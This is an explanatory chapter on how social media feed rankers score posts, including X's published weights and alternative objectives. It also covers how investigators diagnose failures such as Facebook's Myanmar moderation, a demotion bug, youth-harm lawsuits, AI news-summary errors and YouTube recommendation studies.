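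## Building a feed ranker and choosing what it maximises

A feed ranker cannot sort posts until someone has assigned a numerical value to each action it predicts, whereas courts can leave vague how much an unnecessary night in jail matters.

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It has released several versions this year, so its main feed, For You, is a good example of how the parts of a feed ranker fit together.

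### Gathering posts and predicting actions

When a user opens For You, the software narrows a few thousand posts to 35. X (2026) documented the steps in May. A developer went through the fuller August code with the help of AI and published many of the details in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

The software first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, it uses one model to convert the user's history into a list of numbers and another to convert each post into a similar list. It multiplies the user's list by each post's list, number by number, and sums the results. A larger total means a closer match, and the software adds the posts with the largest totals to those it has already collected. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

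A post that is not in the pool cannot appear in the feed, however high it would have scored. The entry rules can also favour some kinds of post. Facebook's pool includes posts with new activity, so a new argument in the comments can make an old post eligible again.

A transformer then estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each post. The May documentation lists 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting and opening the author's profile. Four are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code predicts about sixty quantities, including amounts such as how many seconds the user will spend looking.

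The model scores each post independently of the others in the pool, so the software can reuse the scores if the user refreshes within three minutes.

### Combining the predictions into a score

The ranker multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose Post A is a friend's wedding photograph and Post B is a complaint about a new parking charge. The probabilities and weights here are invented.

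| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score, counting likes only | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Score with weights of 1, 5 and 15 | 0.225 | 0.59 |
| Same, with the anger weight set to zero | 0.175 | 0.34 |

If the ranker counts only likes, it puts the photograph first. If it counts an angry reaction as five likes and a comment as 15, the complaint scores much higher than the photograph, even though the user and the predictions are the same.

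A company worried about anger might set the weight on anger to zero. The complaint would still rank first, because the user is four times as likely to comment on it as on the photograph, and angry people often comment. To put the photograph first, the company would have to cut the comment weight below 4, or keep it at 15 and give anger a weight of about −4.1 or lower. Removing one signal may change the ranking little if another signal carries much of the same information.

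Facebook made a change of this kind in January 2018, under the name "meaningful social interactions". It began to favour posts likely to start exchanges between people, especially friends and family, over posts that people mostly watch or read passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. But a ranker that favours interactions treats an insulting comment the same as a congratulatory one unless another prediction separates them.

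### X's weights

X's August release included its actual weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive ones, using a Business Insider analysis. The two negative weights come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, unofficial notes on each release by a user, Mick.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
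| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the model's estimate of what one particular viewer will do, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers missed this, divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.002.

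*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a personal web page about the older code, makes the same mistake. It equates one reply that the post's author engages with to 150 likes, because the reply had a weight of 75 and a like had a weight of 0.5.

Small errors in predicting rare actions can still change the order of posts. Suppose the wedding photograph and the parking complaint appeared on X, with replies in place of comments. On likes and replies alone, the complaint would score 0.12 and the photograph 0.075. But if the user were just over 0.1 percentage points more likely to mark the complaint "not interested" than the photograph, the photograph would rank first.

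A feed ranker adds several weighted predictions together, so calibration errors can change the order of posts. If the model mistakenly doubles every predicted chance of a reply, the effect is the same as doubling the weight on replies. Rescaling a bail score, by contrast, leaves defendants in the same order.

X also changes the weights often. Mick reports that in a release after an update of 24 November, the weight for "not interested" had gone to −55.72 and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. X may want to show people fewer posts they dislike. But the weights also allow for how common each action is, so X might have changed them only because users began to press a button more or less often.

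### Adjustments after the score

Several rules then lower some posts' scores. An author's second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third about 44 percent, and later ones progressively less, down to a minimum of 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. Another rule penalises posts that closely resemble each other.

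Suppose a favourite author has two original posts scoring 0.60 and 0.58, and a stranger has one scoring 0.50. The author's second post falls to about 0.36 and the stranger's to 0.375, so the stranger's post moves into second place. The model could not make this change itself because it scores each post separately, and whether a user has seen enough of one author depends on the rest of the feed.

The software keeps the top 50 posts, and a separate system decides whether to show each one, put it behind a warning or drop it. Posts from strangers go through 26 checks that aren't applied to posts from followed accounts. One reason is that X sets some of its spam detectors to catch as much spam as possible, which also produces more false positives. A user loses little when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden, but hiding a post from a followed account withholds something the user asked for. Courts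 face the same choice of threshold, and X makes it differently for the two kinds of post.

The software may rearrange the posts again to keep an advertisement from appearing beside something the advertiser would object to.

### Learning from the response

A platform can use the record of each user's responses to train new versions of its model.

These records have the same selective labels problem as bail data, because a platform cannot see how a user would have responded to a post it never showed them. If a model wrongly predicts that a man will ignore gardening posts, the platform will show him none, and its records will contain no evidence of the mistake.

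X partly deals with this by trying out posts its model has little data on. In the August code, the software could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views to around 15th or 16th place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. Mick reports that the follower limit is now 50,000 and that X tries these posts only on people who read the post's language. Each trial may briefly worsen the user's feed in exchange for information.

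### What the published code leaves out

X has promised openness before. Social Media Today reported that the code X published in 2023 was only partial and that X never updated it, despite Elon Musk's promise to do so, though the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* recorded one early update to the file of weights. In January 2026 Musk promised monthly releases, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The August release made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

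Outsiders still lack several things they would need to check a feed:

- The live model. In May, X released a trained model that anyone can run, but it is a miniature with two layers. It illustrates the method without reproducing the predictions that real users get.
- Some settings. X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and its description of the labels states that the ranker ignores predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not find the final switch in the public code and only guesses that it is on.
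- Proof that the live site runs the published code. Readers on Slashdot raised this objection, and publishing more code cannot answer it.

The code is also easy to misread. In 2023 some accounts announced that they had found the ranking weights, but they had actually found settings for a search tool. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* describes the correction. AI tools now make it much easier to go through a large codebase, but people can still misinterpret a number they find.

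Even complete code would give only the weights and the rules. What users see also depends on the predicted probabilities, which come from the behaviour of millions of people. Researchers have to look at real feeds to find out whether a ranker favours hostile posts.

### When engagement and preference differ

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranker with a newest-first baseline, and asked users about the tweets. They preregistered the audit, committing to their analysis in advance.

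The ranker amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political tweets the ranker had picked, so it was failing to find the political content they wanted. This result does not extend to tweets about sport or cooking, where a click may be a better sign of interest. X has since replaced the ranker.

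A newer study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found a similar mismatch on X. Researchers surveyed 715 users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in each user's For You feed and in their feed of followed accounts against those values. X was more likely to amplify posts into For You if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them.

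The researchers' explanation is that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, and the ranker responds to that engagement by showing them more of it. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) adds that Democrats received more of this material, though the reasons are still unclear.

Part of the mismatch may come from how X gathers posts, before it applies any weights. People choose the accounts they follow, presumably with their values in mind, while For You adds posts from accounts they don't follow. Replacing the engagement formula would not remove any mismatch that arises this way.

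Researchers also disagree about which posts get the extra engagement. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which toxic posts, or posts hostile to the other side, got more engagement. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, found that political posts in X users' feeds got more engagement than other posts, but that those hostile to the other party or to democratic norms got no more than moderate political posts.

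A ranker could still spread hostile posts under those conditions. About a third of the political posts in those feeds were hostile, so promoting political posts in general also promotes hostile ones. Reducing the extra weight that political posts gain from replies would then be a more direct remedy than penalising anger.

When people learn what the ranker rewards, they write posts that widen the gap between what readers engage with and what they prefer. If replies carry a high weight, writers have a reason to end a post with a provocative question, whether or not anyone enjoys answering it. X tries to undo this with reply-bait labels, which require another model to guess which posts are written to draw replies.

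### The case for engagement

Engagement data is plentiful, which is a large practical advantage. Participants in Piccardi's study viewed an average of 158 posts a day. If a platform asked each of them one survey question a week, it would get at most one answer for every 1,100 posts and would have to predict the rest, probably from engagement data. Clicks, pauses and replies cover almost every post, cost nothing to collect and arrive within seconds.

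Actions can also reveal interests that people would not think to report. A man may never mention in a survey that he likes videos of canal boats, but he watches every one to the end. Surveys have their own bias, because some people say they want more serious news and then scroll past it.

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. Copying a link to send to someone takes effort, and people usually do it because they think the other person will want to see the post. A reply takes effort too, but it can express delight or contempt. The negative actions also count as engagement, and they are about the most direct statement of preference a feed normally gets. The Knight First Amendment Institute would prefer clearer and more explicit controls, but considers this negative feedback better than nothing.

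So the evidence against maximising engagement is mostly evidence against treating every kind of engagement as approval. A ranker that gave little weight to replies on political posts and a lot to "not interested" clicks would still be maximising engagement, but it might avoid many of the problems Milli and colleagues found.

### Other things a ranker could maximise

#### What users say they want

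Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. It contained less angry, partisan and hostile material, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The Stanford researchers, who built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values a person reports, acknowledge the same risk. A feed that never contradicts its users could be pleasant to use but leave them badly informed about what others think.

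#### Quality ratings

One of the five rankers that Stray and colleagues tested adds news from 95 outlets that outside experts rate as credible, matched to topics the user already follows. This gives the platform a standard that does not depend on clicks. But the ratings do not cover posts by friends, and users who distrust the experts will see the ratings as biased.

Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Their ranker moved a post down if it had at least four. The method works on any post with text. It needs a cutoff, so a post with three features keeps its place while one with four drops far down the feed.

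#### Approval from both sides

A ranker can also favour posts that people in opposing groups both value, an approach called bridging. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, and these invented shares of each party would find a post valuable:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post C | 70% | 10% | 40% | 7% |
| Post D | 35% | 35% | 35% | 12% |

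Ranking by average approval puts C first, but multiplying the two shares puts D first, because a low share from either side lowers the product.

Stray's team used a simpler rule in a ranker called Diverse Approval. A language model judged whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would each find a post valuable, interesting and engaging, and the ranker replaced political posts with ones that met that test for both. Two of the team's other rankers used "bridging" in a different sense. They promoted language that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, regardless of who approved of it, and one of them also demoted insults and moral outrage. A polite argument for a policy that half the country hates could rank well under those two rankers and fail Diverse Approval.

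This approach would give a low rank to an accurate report of an injustice that only one party cares about, and it might do the same to any early warning that most people do not yet believe. It also relies on a language model to judge what "average" partisans value, and those judgments may be stereotyped.

#### Control by the user

Platforms could leave the choice to users. A newest-first feed is the simplest version, though it favours accounts that post constantly. A commenter on Slashdot pointed to Bluesky, a smaller network where people can pick a ranking algorithm, or write one and share it. This keeps one company from deciding what is good for everybody. It probably does little for people who never open the settings, so the company's default still matters a great deal.

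#### Adding a term to the formula

A platform can combine several of these, since most of them can enter the existing formula as an extra prediction with its own weight, much as Meta already predicts whether a user would call a post worth their time. Suppose the user in the first example has a 40 percent chance of calling the wedding photograph worth their time and a 15 percent chance of saying the same of the parking complaint. Under the weights of 1, 5 and 15, the complaint leads by 0.365. The photograph overtakes it only if the new prediction is weighted at least about 1.5 times as heavily as a like. At a weight of 1, the complaint would still come first, even though the company could truthfully announce that it had added user satisfaction to its ranking.

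## Finding what went wrong in a feed

A harmful post passes through several steps before anyone reads it, and a fault in any of them can look the same on the screen. Suppose a man opens Facebook and sees a false claim that his neighbours are planning an attack. Moderators, who remove posts that break the platform's rules, left it up. The feed ranker may have placed it above hundreds of other posts, or he may have seen it only because he follows the author. If the company changes its ranking formula when the problem is that no moderator could read the post, similar posts will keep circulating.

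Usually only the company has the records needed to identify the faulty step. The public has learned about the best-known failures through leaks, lawsuits and outside tests.

### Myanmar in 2017

In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, people on Facebook had called Rohingya dogs and maggots, and some had urged others to kill them.

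The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which investigated the violence, reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate. It called the company's response slow and ineffective, based partly on its own experience. Its staff had reported a post four times that accused a human rights defender of cooperating with the mission, and under which commenters called for his death. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

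Leaving hate speech up on Facebook in Myanmar was a failure of moderation, and would have been one even in a feed with no ranking. In the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Stecklow (2018) found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site in August 2018. In early 2015, only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese. Its translation tool turned a post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw into an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar, so a reviewer who relied on the translation would have found nothing to remove.

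Facebook commissioned a *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies. The assessment concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. The company said it had hired more Burmese speakers, bringing the total to 99. It also said its software had found 63 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before any user reported it, up from 13 percent in late 2017. But this figure covers only the hate speech Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much the company missed.

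Myanmar's army also used Facebook directly. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times in 2018 that as many as 700 people worked on a military operation whose pages appeared to be about pop stars or national heroes. The first military-linked pages and accounts that Facebook removed that August had almost 12 million followers. Those followers could have seen the posts even in a newest-first feed, so part of the harm came from Facebook hosting the pages and failing to detect who ran them.

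Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the stronger claim that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted anti-Rohingya posts and that the company substantially contributed to the abuses. Amnesty drew on interviews and on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In some of the documents, staff warned that ranking by engagement rewarded inflammatory posts. According to one document, more than 70 percent of the views of a video by Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for attacking Muslims, came from people to whom Facebook had shown it after a different video.

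An investigator needs a breakdown of how viewers reached a post, but the document that contains one dates from after 2017. To measure how many views ranking added before the violence, the investigator would have to compare the actual views of anti-Rohingya posts with the views they would have had in a newest-first feed. If the posts had a million views and would have had 600,000 in a newest-first feed, ranking added 400,000. Amnesty's evidence doesn't include this comparison. Facebook's change to favour comments came in January 2018, so it cannot explain the 2017 posts, although the ranker already used engagement before then.

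There is very good evidence that Facebook hosted incitement and lacked the staff to moderate it. Ranking plausibly spread the posts further, but how much further is unknown. It is harder still to establish how much the posts contributed to the violence, because the army planned and carried out the campaign and might have done so without Facebook. The UN mission called for an independent examination of that question and regretted that Facebook could not give it country-specific figures on hate speech. After Amnesty's report, Meta said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given data to UN investigators.

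### Demotions that stopped working

A ranker can also fail even when no one chose a bad target. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the main feed. Outside fact-checkers had already judged the posts dubious, so the software should have pushed them down. According to a leaked internal report described in The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, the feed was spreading the posts instead, and views of them had risen by as much as 30 percent worldwide.

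Suppose a false post about a vaccine has a score of 0.60, and a demotion halves its score to 0.30. A friend's holiday photograph with a score of 0.40 then appears above it. If the demotion fails, the false post returns to 0.60 and appears above the photograph. The engagement predictions and weights have not changed, so someone who checked only the predictions would not find the fault.

Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* adds that the software also failed to properly demote nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers could not find the cause at first. *‘Massive ranking failure’ meant Facebook showed users nudity, violence, and Russian misinformation* (Smith, 2022) says the surges continued until 11 March 2022, even though the company treated the problem as a high priority. Futurism's *Facebook boosted harmful content* reports that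 the fault had existed since 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

An ordinary user had little chance of spotting the fault. Someone who sees four false posts in a week instead of three can't tell that there should have been three, and would probably blame the people who shared them. The engineers could see the total across all users, but outsiders learned of the fault only when the report leaked at the end of March.

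Meta confirmed the fault but disputed how much it mattered. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had traced it to a software bug and fixed it, and that the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". TechHQ quotes him as saying the coverage had "vastly overstated" the problem.

Osborne's statement and the internal report could both be accurate. If views of fact-checked posts were 30 percent above normal for eight weeks and normal for the other 44, the average for the year would rise by less than 5 percent. A long-term average can therefore hide a large surge during an election or a war. The fault was still active when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

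The report's most alarming finding is that up to half of all views in the feed were at "integrity risk". This probably means that about half of all views passed through a part of the system where a demotion could have failed. It does not mean that half of the posts people saw were harmful.

The evidence that software increased views is stronger in this case than in Myanmar, because Meta's engineers measured the increase and the company accepted that a bug caused it. Neither the report nor Meta's reply shows whether the extra views changed what anyone believed.

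### Harm to minors in court

The main claim in the lawsuits over harm to children is that the apps were meant to keep young people using them and worked as intended. The first of these cases to reach a Los Angeles jury concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old woman whose surname the court withheld. According to her, a social media addiction that began in childhood had made her existing mental health problems worse.

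In March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

Kaley's lawyers had to avoid blaming the posts because a 1996 law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. They focused instead on infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ending, and autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. They argued that such features led people to use the platforms for longer and less intentionally.

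Meta replied that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both companies objected throughout the trial that the evidence was moving into other people's content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

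#### What the verdict can show about a ranker

A verdict like this is weaker evidence about the ranker than the headlines suggested. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause, so the jury could have accepted Meta's point that many things affect a teenager's mental health and still found against the company. Nobody could observe how Kaley would have fared without the apps, so the jurors had to judge from her history, expert testimony and the companies' documents.

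Infinite scroll and autoplay are also separate from ranking. A newest-first feed could scroll for ever too. The features probably reinforce each other, though, because a feed without an end is harder to leave when every post is a good guess at what the user will watch. Suppose a company tested four versions of an app and found these averages, which are invented:

| | Feed never ends | Feed stops after 50 posts |
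|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 90 minutes a day | 50 minutes a day |
| Newest first | 60 minutes a day | 40 minutes a day |

Adding an end to the ranked feed saves 40 minutes, and switching the endless feed to newest-first saves 30. Doing both saves only 50 minutes, rather than 70, because the two effects overlap. These numbers cannot be calculated from a single user's history, because she had only one version of the app at a time. They also measure only time, not the harm that the jury had to decide about.

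#### A judge who would not change the algorithm

A case in New Mexico came closer to addressing the ranker. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had sided with the state against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase, without a jury, on whether the company had created a public nuisance. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He compared its platforms to a factory, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children to the factory's pollution.

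The blogger rawveg (2026), in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, quotes the judge's finding that Meta's platforms were a cause of New Mexico's youth mental health crisis and a "substantial contributing factor" to it. This finding covers a whole population, so it is broader than the one about Kaley. But the judge, Biedscheid, granted none of the state's requests on the design of the algorithms. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he found the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".

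The law also limited what he could order. KANW (2026), a New Mexico public radio station, reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. Even without those limits, he would have needed to know what to change. An engineer told to "stop promoting harmful content" would not know which weight to alter. A proposal such as "count a predicted reply to a stranger's post at no more than a predicted like" can be checked, but the state would have needed evidence that it would help.

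Biedscheid did impose limits around the feed, including a cap of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

#### Settlements and missing evidence

Later in August, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with most of the states, subject to court approval. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that it ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified. About 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying a matching amount.

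Most of the terms of Meta's settlement concern time limits, notifications and parental controls. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists one that deals with the ranker itself, an option for users under 18 to have a feed that is not personalised. Comparing teenagers who choose this feed with those who don't would not reveal its effect, because those who do may already be worried about their use. The settlement also gives an independent auditor wide access to Meta's information, which may eventually produce better evidence than the lawsuits have.

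The agreement does not bind individual plaintiffs, as California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) points out. EducationHQ's *Google's YouTube settles over social media harm to kids' mental health* counted more than 3,300 addiction lawsuits pending in California's state courts in mid-2026, and another 2,600 besides. Several of those chosen as test cases have ended without a verdict:

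- In May, Meta settled the first school district case before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026).
- YouTube and then Snap, which owns Snapchat, reached settlements with the next Los Angeles plaintiff. That plaintiff dropped the claim against Meta in July, as TechCrunch's *Social media addiction lawsuit against Meta is dropped* (2026) reported.
- In October, Meta settled during jury selection for another Los Angeles trial, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. That left Snap as the only defendant.
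- On 2 November, Snap settled too, with two teenagers who blamed it for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported the agreement.

A defendant may settle to avoid legal costs or bad publicity, so a settlement doesn't establish that the company caused harm. Settling also keeps evidence out of public view. At the Oakland trial, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental health. If the trial had continued, lawyers could have questioned Zuckerberg about that in front of a jury.

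### News that software rewrites

Software that summarises news can make false claims that nobody posted. In December 2024, some iPhones displayed an alert saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported that he had, though its logo appeared beside the alert. Apple's software had produced the alert by condensing several BBC notifications into one line. Another alert said that police had arrested the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The New York Times had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him.

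After the BBC complained, Apple first said it would label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. Later that year it brought them back as an option, with a warning that a summary could change the meaning of a headline.

The cause is unusually easy to establish here, because anyone can compare the original notifications with the summary and see that the error is only in the summary. But screenshots can't show how common such errors were, because people share a false alert about a suicide and ignore accurate ones about the weather. Calculating an error rate would also require the total number of summaries shown, which only Apple could count.

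Assistants such as ChatGPT can fail in a second way, because many of them choose their sources before they write. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked them questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

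They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The most common problem was sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent of answers. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

One of the errors shows why diagnosis requires more than the final answer. Asked who the pope was, some assistants named Francis, who had died weeks earlier. An assistant may have relied on what its model learned in training, in which case the remedy is to make it search the web. Or it may have searched, picked an old article and summarised it accurately, in which case the remedy is to make it prefer recent pages. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the list of pages the assistant retrieved.

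The study's 45 percent figure includes answers whose facts were right but whose sources were not, so it is not the rate at which assistants get the news wrong. The journalists also asked the assistants to use their own broadcasters' material where possible, which most users would not do, and they worked for organisations that compete with assistants for readers. The study did not compare the answers with human summaries of the same stories. Still, these choices seem unlikely to account for major accuracy problems in one answer out of five.

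The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants. An earlier BBC test had found problems in 51 percent of answers, which suggests the assistants were already improving. But in August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year before. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they had done 31 percent of the time in 2024. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false, so its figure describes how assistants handle falsehoods, not typical questions.

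Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but these percentages can't be applied to the assistants people use in late 2026. A fair comparison would ask the new models the same questions and judge their answers by the same rules.

### YouTube and the path to extremes

In the late 2010s, many journalists and researchers argued that YouTube's recommender led ordinary viewers step by step towards extremists. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this argument in a 2018 New York Times article, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to suggest white supremacist videos. YouTube disputed the general claim, but in 2019 it said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules.

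*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon and colleagues, 2023) tested YouTube's recommendations with 100,000 bots, automated accounts that watch videos and record what the site recommends next. The researchers trained the bots on videos with different political leanings, and the recommendations tended to match each bot's leaning. As the bots kept watching, a growing share of recommendations came from channels the researchers considered problematic, especially for bots trained on right-leaning videos, although the share remained small.

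Such an audit can show what the recommender would offer an account that behaves like the bot, but not how many people behave that way. Suppose a bot reaches an extremist channel by clicking the top recommendation five times in a row. If a real viewer has a 10 percent chance of clicking each of those recommendations, only one in 100,000 viewers would follow the whole path. A bot also has no interests of its own, and it never gets bored, searches for something else or chooses a video because a friend sent it.

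In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found little evidence that recommendations drove people to far-right videos. Viewers often reached those videos from elsewhere on the web, and the rest of their browsing tended to have a similar political slant.

Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. They used a browser extension to record what 1,181 people saw and clicked in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment and often subscribed to such channels. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones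 they saw.

Neither study compares the same person's viewing with and without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube would treat it like that person. One bot then continued with what the person had watched next, while others followed recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan, and the difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan material.

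This is strong evidence against the claim that the recommender leads typical viewers to extremes, at least in the years the studies cover. The evidence is weaker for the period before YouTube's changes in 2019, since only the 2021 study has viewing records from then, and researchers cannot rerun a recommender that no longer exists. A small effect could matter on a site with more than two billion users. If the recommender led one viewer in 10,000 to extremist channels, that would be 200,000 people, and a study of 1,181 would most likely include none of them.

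Reports from volunteers have the opposite weakness, because they include the bad experiences but not the ordinary ones. In Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), people used a browser extension to report videos they wished they had not seen, and 71 percent of those videos had come from recommendations. Viewers might have reported about the same share even if recommendations were no worse than anything else on the site, since recommendations accounted for more than 70 percent of viewing time, according to a YouTube executive in 2018. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

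### Matching a fault to the records

In most of these cases, investigators could see a sign of trouble but lacked the records to identify which part had failed. The table lists what they would need.

| Fault | Visible sign | Records needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators cannot read a language | Users report threats and the platform leaves them up | Reviewers and reports by language, and a fresh check of a random sample of posts |
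| Coordinated accounts pose as ordinary pages | Unrelated pages publish the same claims | Ownership, login and payment data for the pages |
| The ranker favours hostile posts | Hostile posts appear more often than in a newest-first feed | Predictions, weights and final positions for each post, with views under both orderings |
| A demotion stops working | Views of fact-checked posts jump while the number of such posts stays level | Each post's flag, its score before and after demotion, and a log of software changes |
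| A feature prolongs use | Long or late-night sessions that users regret | What started each view, and results from users randomly assigned to have the feature switched off |
| A summary changes the facts | An alert contradicts the article it links to | The original text, the summary, the model version and the number of summaries shown |
| An assistant picks a poor source | A fluent answer is out of date or cites the wrong page | The pages it retrieved, their dates and the text it took from each |
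| A recommender leads viewers to extremes | A viewer's history becomes more extreme over time | Recommendations shown and ignored as well as clicked, plus subscriptions, searches and links from other sites |

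## Testing a feed's effects on its users

A platform's records can show that a ranker moved hostile posts up the feed, but not whether the posts changed how anyone felt. People who already dislike the other party may click on hostile posts more often, and the ranker then shows them more. Their feeds would match their feelings even if the feeds had no influence on them. To test for that influence, researchers randomly choose whose feeds to change, then survey everyone and compare the groups.

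### Measuring feelings about the other party

Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Respondents usually rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

The gap between a Democrat's warmth towards Democrats and her warmth towards Republicans shrinks by the same amount whether she warms to Republicans or cools towards Democrats. Some researchers therefore report only her warmth towards Republicans. Others add questions, such as how comfortable she would be with Republican friends. Because studies use different measures, two of them can report similar numbers for rather different changes.

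To compare effects on questions with different scales, researchers express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation of the gap is 30 degrees, a fall of 3 degrees is 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone in the middle past about 4 percent of the population.

Affective polarization leaves out opinions on policy. A voter can change his mind about immigration without feeling any differently about either party.

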